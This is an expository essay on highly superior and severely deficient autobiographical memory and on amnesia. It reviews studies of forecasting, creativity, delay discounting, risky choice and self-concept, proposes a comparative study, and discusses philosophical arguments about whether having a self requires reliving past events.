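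A group of 33 is large for HSAM but small for detecting an advantage in prediction. The study could reliably have detected an advantage of about half a standard deviation, or one point, which would have cut the usual error roughly in half, but it could easily have missed a smaller one. There is no hint of one in the results, because the HSAM group's predictions were slightly worse than the others', though the group did slightly better on memory.

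Three weeks might have been too soon for superior memory to help, since ordinary people still remember quite a lot about an election then. Levine et al. then compared memory for the facts of the election with memory for feelings, again including 33 people with HSAM. Talbot and colleagues report that those with HSAM were no better than controls at remembering their emotions after six months either.

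The best predictor of accuracy was whether a participant's opinion of the outcome stayed the same. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether Trump's victory would be good for the country. For each point this rating changed between the first and second questionnaires, the error in predicting feelings was about 0.8 points larger. An opinion of an election result is semantic, so someone could hold it without reliving anything. Levine and colleagues describe a similar effect in students who recalled how anxious they had been before an exam. Those who had since learned that they did well underestimated their earlier anxiety, and those who had done badly overestimated it.

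Affective working memory, the ability to hold a feeling in mind for a short time, also seems to help people predict their feelings. The Psychologist reported in 2023 that Americans who were better at this were also better at predicting how they would feel about the 2020 election result. If forecasting depends mainly on stable opinions and short-term control of feelings, remembering every day since 1990 shouldn't help much.

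Elections may be a poor test of the camping example, though, because by October 2016 most Americans had strong opinions about Trump and had spent months hearing what his victory would mean. Someone deciding whether to move in with a particular friend has less public information, so her memories of living with other people might matter more.

### Finding new uses for a brick

Plans sometimes require new ideas, and some evidence suggests that episodic memory helps people have them. Daviddi, Orwig and colleagues (2022), in *Individuals with highly superior autobiographical memory do not show enhanced creative thinking*, cite experiments in which a brief exercise in recalling the details of a recent event helped people think of more uses for everyday objects. They gave three tests of creative thinking by video call to 14 Italians with HSAM and 28 controls of similar age, gender and education.

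In the first test, participants had three minutes per object to list unusual uses for a brick, a newspaper and a shoe. In the second, they listed consequences of unlikely situations, such as people being able to fly or to understand animals. In the third, they tried to solve thirty puzzles by finding a word that goes with three others, as "bowl" goes with "dust", "cereal" and "fish". Judges who did not know the researchers' hypothesis scored the first two tests for the number, originality, variety and detail of the ideas.

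The people with HSAM averaged 17.0 uses and the controls 18.3. For consequences, the averages were 14.8 and 14.5. The HSAM group solved an average of 17.2 word puzzles, and the controls solved 17.7. The groups did not differ significantly on originality or detail either. Daviddi and colleagues acknowledge that, with only 14 people in the HSAM group, the study could have missed a moderate advantage.

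The HSAM group came up with consequences in fewer categories than the controls did, but the difference was significant only after the researchers adjusted for how many new ideas each person had. They made dozens of comparisons, so one such result could easily be due to chance.

Participants also said which of their ideas they already knew and which had just occurred to them. For the brick, newspaper and shoe, people with HSAM reported 11.4 old ideas and controls 11.3. People with HSAM presumably remember many more occasions involving shoes, but this did not give them more ideas. Daviddi and colleagues suggest that rehearsing memories makes them easier to recall but not easier to recombine. They also cite a study in which people who imagined future events in more detail did better on such tests, while those who remembered past events in more detail did not.

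RS's results are compatible with this. She had an advantage when she imagined her own life, but the creativity tests were about other things, such as bricks and talking animals. A large store of personal memories may help people imagine their own future in more detail but help little with anything else.

None of the twenty HSAM studies in Talbot and colleagues' review, which covers work up to February 2023, had studying how people choose between options as a stated aim. The closest results are about flexible thinking. AJ had difficulty with a card-sorting test in which people must notice when the rule changes, while other people with HSAM performed normally on different tests of mental control. As a group, people with HSAM tolerate ambiguity less well than controls, which might make open decisions uncomfortable but wouldn't necessarily make them worse.

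### Planning with SDAM

The first three people with SDAM had trouble imagining future events, which fits Schacter and Addis's theory. However, some people with much worse memories can imagine the future well. Jon has had amnesia since early in life, and his hippocampi are about half the usual volume. Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis (2010), in *Imagining fictitious and future experiences*, found that he could imagine rich future scenes. HC, a woman who also has developmental amnesia, had done badly on such a task in an earlier study. Hurley, Maguire and Vargha-Khadem (2011), in *Patient HC with developmental amnesia can construct future scenarios*, scored her descriptions by two methods and reached the opposite conclusion.

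These cases make it less likely that imagining the future requires being able to recall many past episodes. Jon's remaining hippocampal tissue is still active during brain scans, and it may be enough for him to construct scenes from general knowledge. People with SDAM may imagine the future poorly because they have trouble constructing scenes, rather than because their memory is poor.

People with SDAM have completed long projects. DR finished a master's degree, Nicholas Watkins became a physicist, and Susie McKinnon worked as a retirement specialist, a job that presumably involved other people's plans for the future. Getting a degree requires many decisions to work now for something later, and it's hard to see how someone indifferent to the future could keep making them.

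These successes don't rule out an effect of SDAM on planning, because researchers looked for SDAM in people who function well. Extra effort, calendars and help from other people may also hide difficulties with planning. The SDAM studies described above examined memory, imagination and the brain rather than choices. The closest available evidence on choices comes from people with episodic amnesia.

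### Money now or money later

Researchers often study choices about the future with delay discounting, which is the tendency to value a reward less the longer one has to wait for it. A participant might choose between $100 in six months and $50 now, then between $100 in six months and $90 now, and so on, until the researcher finds an amount now that she values equally. A common formula for her choices is

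V = A ÷ (1 + kD)

where A is the later reward, D is the delay, V is the amount now that she values equally, and k measures how steeply she discounts.

Suppose Ana values $100 in six months as much as $80 now. With the delay measured in months, her k is about 0.042, and the formula predicts that she will value $100 in a year at about $67. Ben values $100 in six months at only $40, so his k is 0.25 and the formula predicts that he will value $100 in a year at $25. Someone who lived only in the present would discount the future more steeply than Ben, or might choose haphazardly because the delays meant nothing to him.

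In *Future decision-making without episodic mental time travel*, Kwan, Craver and colleagues (2011) asked K.C. to choose between immediate and delayed rewards. He discounted later rewards systematically and no more steeply than some of the controls. He could therefore place a sensible value on money he would receive at a time he couldn't imagine. Rosenbaum et al. (2022) report that this study and a later one found much the same in people with hippocampal damage, who chose larger later rewards over smaller immediate ones about as often as healthy controls.

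The task shows that valuing a future reward doesn't require imagining oneself receiving it. K.C. knew that money buys things and that waiting has a drawback, which may be all the task requires. The researcher supplied both options and the dates, so the task doesn't show whether he would have saved for a holiday on his own initiative.

Imagination may still make people more patient. Healthy people tend to discount future rewards less when a researcher reminds them of something they have planned for the time a reward is due. Kwan, Craver and colleagues examined this effect in *Cueing the personal future to reduce discounting in intertemporal choice*, after finding that people with amnesia did not discount abnormally steeply. In a reply to Kwan's group (separate from the paper that named SDAM), Palombo et al. (2015) treat the hippocampus's contribution to decisions as a subject for further research.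 Both sides can be right if imagining a reward helps people wait for it but isn't necessary for waiting.

### "Stuck in time"

In *Individuals with episodic amnesia are not stuck in time* (2014), Craver, Kwan and colleagues reject a metaphor that writers on amnesia have often applied to people like K.C. They treat delay discounting as one part of a wider ability to think about time. Carl Craver, a philosopher, objects that people made the claim sound like a finding without doing the experiments. "Have you actually tested what they know about time?" he asks in WashU's *Those with episodic amnesia are not ‘stuck in time’* (2014), and says the answer is no.

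K.C.'s choices count against the metaphor if it means that people with amnesia care only about the present, but his "blankness" about the future supports it if it means that they cannot mentally visit other times. A person can know that next year is coming and prefer to be richer then, without being able to picture a day of it.

### Regret and certainty

According to one theory, people choose between risks partly by imagining regret. Given a choice between a certain $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000, many people take the certain $3,000. But when the choice is between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000, many of the same people prefer the 20% chance of $4,000.

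These preferences conflict with the standard theory of rational choice, which says that people should weigh the value of each outcome by its probability. If u is the value she puts on a sum of money, and nothing is worth zero, her first choice implies

u($3,000) > 0.8 × u($4,000)

Dividing both sides by four gives

0.25 × u($3,000) > 0.2 × u($4,000)

so she should choose the chance of $3,000 in the second case too. The pattern is a version of a paradox that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953.

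On the regret theory, she takes the certain money because she can imagine how she would feel if she gambled and got nothing. In the second case she will probably get nothing either way, so she has less to blame herself for. In *An Allais paradox without mental time travel*, Craver, Cova and colleagues saw that, if this theory is right, people with amnesia who can't imagine their personal futures shouldn't be able to anticipate regret, so their choices should be consistent. As the title indicates, the paradox appears without mental time travel, which suggests that people can prefer certainty without first picturing their own disappointment. They may just know that a sure thing is safe and that losing one is unpleasant.

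### Learning from many small losses

People with amnesia do worse at the Iowa Gambling Task, in which a player takes cards from four decks. In the usual version, every card from two of the decks wins $100, but occasional penalties total $1,250 per ten cards, so the player loses $250 for every ten she takes. Cards from the other two decks win only $50, but the penalties total $250 per ten cards, so she gains $250. Most healthy players gradually move to the second pair.

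People with amnesia from hippocampal damage don't develop a clear preference for the better decks of cards, even after many draws. Rosenbaum, Kwan and colleagues note in *No evidence of risk-taking or impulsive behaviour* that researchers have taken this to mean that complex decisions depend on remembering past outcomes. They studied one person with episodic amnesia and found no sign of recklessness or impulsiveness. In her 2015 dissertation, *Individuals With Amnesia are not Stuck in Time*, Kwan also used risky and delayed choices to test whether several people with amnesia were prone to risk or careless about the future. She concluded that people with amnesia are not "stuck in time".

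The tasks differ in how much the player has to remember, which makes the findings easier to reconcile. In the delay and Allais tasks, she can see the amounts, the delays and the odds. In the Iowa task, she has to work out the amounts and odds from cards she has already turned over, and a person who forgets the penalties will keep returning to the decks with the big wins. She could have normal preferences and still choose badly because she doesn't know what the decks contain.

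People with SDAM should have less trouble with the Iowa task than people with severe amnesia, since they remembered details of the hospital tour at least as well as controls for 12 hours, and a session with the cards is much shorter. They might do worse if the task were spread over a month, with a few cards each week and no notes. A person with SDAM who noticed after the first session that two of the decks were bad could remember that as a fact. She would be at a disadvantage only if she hadn't yet seen the pattern and had to recall individual penalties to find it.

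The woman with SDAM who once went camping turned the experience into a fact about herself when she concluded that she didn't like it. That fact can help her choose a hotel over a campsite, but it may mislead her if she disliked camping only because of the rain. Someone who remembers the wet ground could work out that a dry week in July would be different. Ordinary memory would then be most useful when a new decision depends on something the person hadn't thought about at the time.

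It is less certain that people with SDAM would discount delayed rewards normally. K.C. had about thirty years of ordinary remembering before his accident and could have learned to value the future then. His results show only that he could keep doing so without episodic memory. Giving people with SDAM the same task would test whether someone can develop normal patience without reliving the past. The task would also be cheap to run because it needs only a list of choices between sums of money.

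## Measuring the self when episodic memory is missing

Susie McKinnon may have been right when she described herself to Brian Levine as "extremely stable". But none of the SDAM studies described so far checked whether people with the condition describe themselves consistently from month to month, or whether their friends would agree. Researchers on HSAM have measured traits such as anxiety and absorption, but they relied on self-report. Psychologists have ways of testing self-knowledge and felt continuity, but they have used them mainly on people with amnesia, including K.C., whose choices between sooner and later rewards were unremarkable.

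### Rating one's own traits

In the simplest test, a participant rates how well adjectives such as "kind" or "lazy" describe her. The researcher checks whether she gives the same ratings later, and whether someone who knows her well rates her similarly. Both checks are needed because a participant who has always wrongly believed that she is generous will give herself the same rating each time.

In *Self-Knowledge of an Amnesic Patient*, Klein, Loftus and Kihlstrom (1996) used this test with W.J., an 18-year-old student who injured her head in a fall at the start of her second term at college. Five days later, she could not recall any event from the previous six or seven months, which included her whole first term. She knew which classes she had taken and the names of her friends and teachers, but could not remember sitting in any particular class or doing anything with those friends.

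At that point she rated how well 80 adjectives had described her since she arrived at college, on a scale from "not at all" to "definitely". She did this again four weeks later, after her memories from before the fall had returned. Her boyfriend also rated her, and two other student couples completed the same questionnaire for comparison. W.J.'s ratings during her amnesia were consistent with those she gave after it. If people judged their traits by recalling what they had done, she would have had little to base her first ratings on, and her answers should have changed when the memories came back.

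W.J. still had many memories from before college, however, and could have based her ratings on those. K.C. could not recall any event from his life. Klein and colleagues report that when Endel Tulving had him rate a list of adjectives twice, he gave the same answer for 78% of them, and his ratings agreed with his mother's for 73%.

Those percentages are hard to judge without knowing how much agreement to expect by chance. If K.C. and his mother had answered only yes or no, and each had said yes to 70% of the adjectives, they would have agreed on 58% of them (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) even if their answers were unrelated. By that standard, 73% is good but far from perfect. However, K.C. agreed with his mother almost as often as he agreed with himself, so she could hardly have matched him much better.

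But his mother was not an independent witness. She may have told him throughout his childhood that he was stubborn, and he could have remembered this as a fact without recalling any episode of it or working it out from his own behaviour. The same problem would arise in testing people with SDAM, such as the military veteran who knew his past largely from family and friends.

Evidence from a larger group suggests that self-ratings in amnesia are stable but less reliably accurate. *Who Are You* studied seven people with severe anterograde amnesia, an inability to form lasting new memories, caused by damage to the medial temporal lobes, the area that includes the hippocampus. Over a year, they repeatedly completed a questionnaire on the "Big Five", a standard set of broad personality traits such as extraversion. Their ratings were stable but differed from their caregivers' ratings of them. The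 differences shrank when the caregivers rated the patients as they had been in the past, so the patients may have been describing their past selves.

A man known as PS had a much more extreme version of this problem. After a stroke, he believed he was on shore leave from the navy, which he had left more than forty years earlier. He had a definite view of who he was, but it was decades out of date.

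Some people with amnesia are also less sure what they are like. Stendardi, De Luca and colleagues (2023), in *Retrograde amnesia abolishes the self-reference effect in anterograde memory*, tested S.G., who had lost memories of his past after his brain was starved of oxygen. He was less certain than usual about his personality traits. Most people remember an adjective better after considering whether it describes them than after considering whether it describes someone else. S.G. did not have this advantage, but two patients with brain damage and no loss of past memories did.

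Knowledge of one's traits may also be unusually robust. After studying a patient with autism, Klein (2002) concluded that the mind may have systems specialised for learning about one's own personality. If so, a good score on a list of trait adjectives would be weak evidence that the rest of a person's self-concept is intact.

### The facts behind an "I am"

Other tests let people describe themselves in their own words. In the Twenty Statements Test, a participant completes twenty sentences beginning "I am". The answers might be roles ("I am a mother"), traits ("I am honest") or passing states ("I am hungry"). Mood affects the answers. *Semantic Self-Images and Well-Being in Young and Older Adults* cites a study in which people who felt happy or angry described themselves in more abstract terms than people who felt sad or afraid. People with HSAM seem to be more anxious than average, so they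 might complete the sentences differently for reasons unrelated to memory.

Grilli and Verfaellie (2015), in *Supporting the self-concept with memory*, used a version of this test to find out what kind of memory supports people's beliefs about themselves. They compared eight people with amnesia from medial temporal lobe damage to twelve healthy adults, according to *Matthew Dennis Grilli*, BIO5's list of his publications. Each participant completed eight "I am" statements and ranked them. For each of the top four, they explained in their own words why it described them, then tried to recall six specific events that supported it, 24 in all.

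In both groups, the explanations consisted mostly of personal semantics, or facts about one's own life. A healthy woman explaining "I am a teacher", for example, would be more likely to say that she had taught chemistry at the same school for twelve years than to describe a lesson. When the researchers asked for specific events, the healthy adults mostly recalled them and the people with amnesia did not. The healthy adults could therefore remember events, but relied mainly on facts when given the choice.

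This is good evidence that people can justify their beliefs about themselves without episodic memory, but weaker evidence about how they formed those beliefs. The chemistry teacher may have decided that she was patient after one memorable afternoon with a struggling pupil, and may mention only her twelve years of teaching because that is quicker to explain.

The people with amnesia also gave fewer personal facts than the healthy adults, especially in support of traits. The gap was probably wider for traits because supporting a claim to be patient, for example, means summing up one's behaviour on many occasions, whereas roles come with ready-made facts, such as an employer's name or the number of one's children.

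However, the shortage of facts might come directly from the brain damage rather than from the loss of episodic memory. Grilli and Verfaellie distinguish "experience-near" facts, which include some of the time and place of an experience, from more abstract "experience-far" facts. In their review of research on amnesia, *Personal semantic memory*, they conclude that retrieving autobiographical facts depends partly on the medial temporal lobe, though less than retrieving events does. Damage there could therefore reduce memory for both facts and events.

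DR, the Italian woman with SDAM, by contrast gave far more semantic details than controls did in her Autobiographical Interview. She was describing events rather than explaining her traits, so the results are not directly comparable, but they give no reason to expect people with SDAM to lack facts about themselves.

*Autobiographical memory and amnesia* (Rathbone, Moulin and Conway, 2009) describes PJM, an academic who had a bicycle accident at 35 and lost her memories of roughly the previous 18 months. During that time she had decided to have a second child, given birth and moved house. The researchers gave her the I Am Memory Task, in which a person writes four "I am" statements and then lists eight memories related to each. PJM wrote that she was a mum, active, academic and the survivor of an accident.

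She listed only 15 of the 32 memories, and most of these were things she knew rather than events she remembered. "I have those facts I can tell you, not 'memories'", she said. Rathbone and colleagues nevertheless judged that she had a coherent and continuous sense of self. Unlike PS, she had also updated it to include being the survivor of an accident, even though she felt she had no memories from around that time.

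The clearest sign of a gap in self-knowledge comes from SA, a woman with retrograde amnesia. Charlesworth (2015), in *The Accessibility and Organisation of Self Statements in Autobiographical Memory*, measured how readily people can produce statements about who they are, who they were and who they hope to be. SA produced them as readily as controls, but she gave no psychological descriptions of her present self, such as "I am kind".

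Another experiment by Charlesworth suggests a possible reason. People listed more self-statements, particularly psychological ones, after recalling an event from their lives. Remembering what they have done may remind people of what they are like, and SA had fewer memories to draw on. But when Charlesworth tested a group of people with severe memory impairment, those with worse episodic memory did not have more trouble producing psychological statements. Unlike SA, the group had difficulty producing self-statements in general.

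SA's result is also compatible with those of W.J. and K.C., because they judged adjectives that the researchers gave them, whereas SA had to think of her own. Someone may know that she is kind and still not think to mention it. Giving people with SDAM both tasks would be useful, since anyone who could rate her traits accurately but never volunteered them would presumably have a problem with retrieval rather than a gap in her self-concept.

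### Chapters and continuity

A person's life story involves more than a list of traits. The psychologist Dan McAdams developed an interview in which people imagine their lives as a book, divide it into chapters, briefly summarise the plot of each, and then describe a few key events. The interviews took two to six hours in *Perfection is a sad and lonely place*, a study of students struggling with perfectionism. Researchers can then score how well people connect events with one another and with who they have become.

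In *The Life Stories of Adults with Amnesia*, Grilli, Wank and Verfaellie (2017) examined whether people with medial temporal lobe damage can still divide their lives into chapters. They concluded that this part of the brain helps people form chapters and retrieve how they relate in time. A man who cannot retain new experiences might therefore have no chapter for the years since his injury, and might be unsure whether his first marriage came before or after his years abroad.

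People with SDAM may not have this difficulty. DR put events from her life in order about as accurately as controls did. But she compared two events at a time, which is easier than organising an entire life.

A life story can be well organised even if its narrator feels little connection with her earlier self, so felt continuity needs a separate measure. *The Persistence of the Self over Time in Mild Cognitive Impairment* describes an interview designed to measure it. The participant first writes twenty statements about who she is now and twenty about who she was in her early twenties. The interviewer then asks how she has changed, how she has stayed the same, and whether and why she considers herself the same person. The interview can measure both how firmly someone believes in their own continuity and how well they explain it. A man who answers "Of course I am. Who else would I be?" believes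 in it firmly but has barely explained it.

*The Seven Selves of Dementia* cites research in which 79% of people with dementia had a sense of continuity, and the rest had poorer psychological health. It also reports Tippett and colleagues' suggestion that people with Alzheimer's disease may maintain continuity by constructing a life narrative from semantic memory when they can no longer recall particular events.

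The most direct test in amnesia is reported in a University of Auckland research poster, *Do episodic & semantic autobiographical memory contribute to self-continuity* (Davis, 2023). Davis compared 19 healthy men with three men with amnesia (DG, aged 54; BL, 58; and DA, 68) whose episodic memory was impaired to different degrees but whose semantic memory for their lives was relatively intact. Each man completed a life-story interview and a continuity interview. None of the three with amnesia differed significantly from the healthy men in how well he reasoned about his life or in his sense of persisting through time.

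This counts against Tulving's view that re-experiencing the past gives people their sense of persisting through time. But the study could have detected only a large deficit. In the single-case test that Conti and colleagues used for DR, a man compared with 19 controls differs significantly only if he scores at least about 2.2 standard deviations below their average. A man whose felt continuity was lower than that of nine in ten healthy men would not reach that threshold.

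With a computer program that analyses wording, Davis found that two of the men, DG and DA, used less scene-setting language in their stories. DG also used less language that moved the plot forward. These differences did not significantly affect the men's scores for reasoning about their lives, perhaps because scene-setting draws more on episodic detail than reasoning does.

The life-story result may partly reflect general storytelling ability. *Narrative construction is intact in episodic amnesia* concludes that people with this kind of amnesia can still put a story together. A man who knows the main facts of his life and how stories usually go could produce a well-connected account of it without remembering any of the events. His account would still be a life story, but he might relate to it much as a biographer would. The continuity interview is the more important of Davis's two tests because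 it asks whether the man feels that he is the person in the story.

### Repeated and unique events

People with SDAM can often say what they used to do, even if they cannot relive any particular occasion. One recent study suggests that such habits may matter more to identity than single events do. In *Retrieval processes, phenomenology, and importance for self-identity of unique vs. repeated events*, Markostamou, Tanguay and Kvavilashvili (2026) showed 60 adults everyday nouns and asked for a memory related to each, either of a unique event, such as visiting one's parents last Sunday, or of a repeated one, such as visiting them every Sunday. Half the memories came from the past year and half from when the participants were between 10 and 15.

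Participants rated from 1 to 5 how far each event had become "a central part of your identity and life story". Repeated events averaged 2.50 and unique events 2.22, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. The difference was clear for events from the past year but not significant for those from childhood. Participants also rated repeated events, both recent and from childhood, as more important than unique ones in defining a period of their lives.

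Both averages for identity were below the middle of the scale, probably because of how the researchers prompted the memories. A word like "table" is more likely to remind someone of a family dinner than of the day her father died. The study therefore suggests that ordinary habits matter more to identity than ordinary occasions, but it provides little evidence about the rare events that people regard as turning points.

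Participants rated their memories of repeated events just as vivid as their memories of unique ones, although the Autobiographical Interview counts repeated events as external details. This classification therefore doesn't establish that people with SDAM keep the memories that matter most. A woman who thinks of Sunday lunches with her parents may picture the dining room and smell the gravy, whereas someone with SDAM may know only that the lunches took place. *The shared and unique neural correlates of personal semantic, general semantic* reports that in 48 people, general facts, autobiographical facts, repeated events and unique events all engaged a common brain network, but to different degrees. This is another reason not to treat repeated events as plain facts.

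A better test would be to ask people with SDAM to rate the importance of their own habits. If their ratings were as high as other people's, that would suggest that a habit's importance does not depend on reliving it.

### Acquired and lifelong deficits

The results from amnesia don't automatically apply to SDAM, because W.J. and K.C. remembered normally for years before their injuries, whereas SDAM is lifelong. The table shows what a normal self-concept would suggest in different cases.

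| Person or group | When the deficit began | Other differences | What a normal self-concept would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| W.J. | At 18, and lasted a few weeks | She kept her earlier memories and general facts about her life | People can keep a self-concept during a short loss of recent events |
| K.C. | At about 30 | Brain damage; severely impaired sense of past and future | People can keep a self-concept for years without recalling any events |
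| People with developmental amnesia, such as HC and Jon | Early in life | Damage to the hippocampus; some events may remain | People can form a self-concept with few detailed memories of events |
| People with SDAM | Apparently always | Often little or no mental imagery | People can form a self-concept without reliving events |

SDAM also differs from amnesia in severity. Klein, German and colleagues (2004) note in *A Theory of Autobiographical Memory* that K.C. could play a hand of bridge but forgot what had happened if the telephone rang in the middle. D.B., who suffered brain damage after a cardiac arrest, didn't know the year or his own age and was unaware that he had a past. Klein and colleagues argue that both men's main problem was a damaged sense of personal time, and that this caused their loss of episodic memory. They point out that other people who have lost the memories of their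 entire lives can still understand the present and anticipate the future.

If they are right, we could learn little about SDAM from weak felt continuity in K.C. or D.B., because their damaged sense of time could be the cause. People with SDAM know what year it is and make plans. They also learn new facts about themselves, so their self-concepts should be less likely to go out of date than those of people with severe anterograde amnesia. McKinnon has nearly the opposite problem from PS, because in her own mind she has always been the age she is now.

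People with SDAM are hard to compare with people with acquired amnesia because the two groups differ in both when their deficit began and how severe it is. If people with SDAM described themselves more accurately, this might be because they have had a lifetime to adapt, or because their memories are less impaired. People with developmental amnesia could help separate these explanations, because their deficit begins early, as in SDAM, but involves brain damage, as in acquired amnesia. However, they are rare and may still remember some events.

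Research on amnesia is even less informative about HSAM, because it can show the effects of having fewer memories but not whether having more would give people a clearer self-concept or a stronger sense of continuity.

### A study that would test both groups

A better study would give the same measures to people with HSAM, people with SDAM and controls. The largest published HSAM group had 33 people, so 30 would be a realistic target for that group. With 30 controls, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation between the two groups. Controls are much easier to find, and testing 120 of them would reduce the detectable difference to just under 0.6 standard deviations. The SDAM group could be larger, perhaps 60, because many people report having the condition.

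Researchers should select people with SDAM by testing their memory as well as considering their complaints. They could give the Autobiographical Interview and stage an event, such as the hospital tour, then test memory for the event a month later. They should also recruit people with aphantasia who can still relive their past, if they can find enough of them. If only the SDAM group had weak felt continuity, a lack of imagery would be an unlikely explanation. All participants should complete questionnaires on mood and obsessional symptoms, because either could affect how they describe themselves.

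| Measure | Procedure | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Trait ratings | Rate 80 adjectives at the start, after a month and after a year | Ask two people who know the participant to rate her, including one who met her recently |
| "I am" statements | Write eight statements, give reasons for four and then try to recall events supporting them | Score facts and events separately |
| Life story | Divide life into chapters and explain how one led to another | Score the connections rather than the vividness, and also have participants tell a story from a picture book |
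| Felt continuity | Compare oneself now with oneself at twenty | Remove remarks about memory before scoring, so that scorers cannot guess the group |

People tend to call themselves and their friends kind, so a participant's trait ratings of herself will partly agree even with the ratings a stranger receives from a friend. Researchers could measure this background agreement by pairing each participant with someone else's friend, then check how much more closely her own friends' ratings match hers. To avoid relying entirely on what friends have told her, they could also message her phone several times a day for two weeks to ask what she is doing and with whom, which would not require her to remember anything. If she calls herself sociable but spends nearly all her free time alone, she may be wrong about herself.

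Charlesworth's experiment suggests a useful test for people with HSAM. If recalling an event helps people think of psychological descriptions of themselves, people with HSAM might produce more such descriptions than controls do. They might also gain less from being asked to recall an event first, since memories often come to them unprompted.

Researchers should also ask how close past events feel. Halilova (2019) describes research in which people judged their present selves more negatively when a bad past experience felt close. Jill Price says that remembering a day is like reliving it, so her old failures may affect her opinion of herself for much longer than other people's failures affect theirs. McKinnon's failures should affect her less, unless she has drawn conclusions from them about what she is like.

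Finding no significant difference between the groups would not show that they were the same. Before collecting data, the researchers should decide the smallest difference that would matter, and then test whether the results rule out a difference that large. Suppose they chose half a standard deviation for felt continuity. With 60 people with SDAM and 120 controls, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.3 standard deviations either side of the observed difference. An observed deficit of 0.1 standard deviations would then rule out a true deficit of 0.5, but an observed deficit of 0.3 would not.

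## Whether selfhood depends on remembering

Even if such a study found that people with SDAM know their own traits as well as anyone does, a philosopher could object that knowing one's traits is not what makes someone a self. An argument from SDAM therefore has to specify the kind of selfhood it concerns. The most promising version is about the self-concept:

1. People with SDAM cannot relive any event from their past.
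2. People with SDAM have a self-concept, since they can describe their traits, roles and convictions in detail and live by them.
3. So a person can have a self-concept without being able to relive her past.

If Susie McKinnon cannot relive anything from her past and has a self-concept, her case alone is enough to show that reliving isn't necessary for having one. This would hold even if half the other people said to have severely deficient autobiographical memory turned out to have something else. The small number of known cases therefore matters less here than it does for the experiments.

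The "episodic necessity hypothesis", as the philosopher Carl Craver calls it, holds that a person needs episodic memory to be a self. In 2012 Craver used evidence from people with amnesia to argue against many versions of it. "Self" can mean numerical identity, felt continuity, self-concept or life story, and a self could depend on episodic memory to form, to persist, or because memory is part of what a self is. These distinctions give at least twelve versions of the hypothesis, and a case that refutes one may leave the others untouched.

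### Whether people with SDAM relive anything

The evidence for the first premise is largely what people say about their own minds, and the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel distrusts such reports. As Brons recounts, Schwitzgebel reasons that people who claim to have no mental images should do far worse than others at tasks that seem to call for them, such as judging whether one drawing is a rotated version of another. He finds no evidence of such a gap, so he concludes that people have similar imagery and differ mainly in how they describe it. Someone could argue similarly about SDAM. Perhaps McKinnon relives her wedding much as other people relive theirs, but doesn't think of it as reliving.

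Brons replies that people can be wrong about the details of their experience without being wrong about whether they have it at all. People without imagery may also do the task another way, such as by describing the shape in words. Most studies compared people with weak imagery to people with strong imagery, which could hide the effect of having none. Similarly, if a test requires reading only an occasional short word, poor readers will do about as well as good ones, and only people who can't read will fail.

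SDAM is less open to Schwitzgebel's objection because people with SDAM perform differently on some tests. For example, they forgot the hospital tour faster than controls did. This makes it more credible that their memories are unusual, but the evidence that they relive nothing is still mainly their own reports.

People with SDAM might also relive events unconsciously. Brons takes this possibility from the neuroscientist Sen Cheng and the philosopher Markus Werning, who suggested in 2016 that a person can replay an episode without being aware of it. A woman might then retrieve the full memory of her wedding but be aware only of the facts. Brons thinks the brain scans of the first three people with SDAM count against this, because the scans lacked the activity typical of reliving. Those scans are weak evidence, so it is safer to read the first premise as a claim about conscious reliving.

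The first premise is about reliving, not episodic memory as a whole. Brons distinguishes the two by arguing that episodic memory combines at least three faculties, which he calls modal, personal and affective memory. A man remembering his graduation may hear the music again (modal), remember the event as something that happened to him (personal) and feel attached to it (affective). Brons thinks that people with SDAM lack only the modal part, and partly make up for its absence by storing experiences as descriptions. If so, their self-concepts might still depend on the other two parts.

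Frontal leucotomies, operations performed in the first half of the twentieth century that damaged the front of the brain, provide some evidence that affective memory matters to the self. Some patients still knew the facts of their lives but took no interest in them, and lost their sense of continuing as the same person. The operation may have damaged much else, but these cases suggest that caring about one's past could matter more to selfhood than picturing it.

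It is less clear that people with SDAM have affective memory. Brons infers that they do because otherwise they would be like the leucotomy patients, and they obviously aren't. But this inference assumes that nobody can have a normal sense of self without affective memory, so it can't be evidence for that claim. McKinnon, who knows about the attack on her husband but has kept none of the fear, may be a counterexample.

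Andrea Blomkvist instead attributes aphantasia to a malfunction in a single system for remembering and imagining events. If SDAM has a similar cause, people with it have one faculty that works badly, but it might still work well enough to support a self. *Aphantasia and Imageless Episodic Memory* (2026) presents aphantasia as a problem for the standard philosophical view that episodic memory requires a mental image. On that view, a woman with no image of her wedding cannot have an episodic memory of it, however much she knows about it. These disagreements affect whether we should say that people with SDAM have episodic memory, but not whether they can relive events.

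### What kind of self they have

The second premise is easiest to defend for the self-concept. McKinnon has firm opinions, left the Catholic Church and married a man her father disapproved of. However, knowing one's traits may be too easy a test. *The sense of diachronic personal identity* (Klein, 2012) reports that Klein's group had studied people with conditions including amnesia, autism and Alzheimer's disease, and had yet to find a patient who could not describe their own personality reliably and accurately. Klein may be too optimistic about accuracy, since the seven people with severe amnesia whose caregivers also rated them seemed to be describing their past selves. But if trait knowledge survives almost anything, its survival in SDAM tells us little about the rest of the self. The second premise therefore also mentions roles and convictions, and requires people to live by them.

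The premise is much weaker if we replace "self-concept" with "felt continuity". Researchers have measured felt continuity in a few men with amnesia but apparently not in anyone with SDAM. McKinnon's feeling that she has always been her present age is hard to classify. Klein suggests that trait knowledge may be the "bedrock" of people's sense that they continue through time. This would explain how someone could feel continuous without reliving any events, because a belief like "I am stubborn" can apply to sixty years of a person's life.

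His main example is D.B., who was 79 when tested and could not recall anything he had ever done. He knew which high school he had attended but not the year of his birth, and said that the British had discovered America in 1812. His ratings of his own traits were nevertheless consistent and agreed with how others saw him. When Klein asked whether he was the same person as before his heart attack, D.B. replied "well not really", citing his trouble remembering. But he said that of course he had lived a long life and hoped to continue.

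Klein takes this as evidence of an "apparently intact sense of an enduring self". The words "well not really" only weakly support that reading, and eight years earlier Klein and his colleagues had described D.B. as unaware that he had a past. The proposal about traits is also difficult to test, because if every patient keeps their trait knowledge, nobody can check whether a person who lost it would stop feeling continuous.

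Trait knowledge might also make a person feel permanent without making her feel that she has come through a series of changes, because a list of traits has no dates. This would fit McKinnon, who isn't aware of ever having been anyone different.

Felt continuity is also different from numerical identity, which was John Locke's subject. In 1689 he claimed that a person's identity reaches as far back as her consciousness of past actions and thoughts. Most readers take him to mean that she is the same person as whoever did the things she can remember doing.

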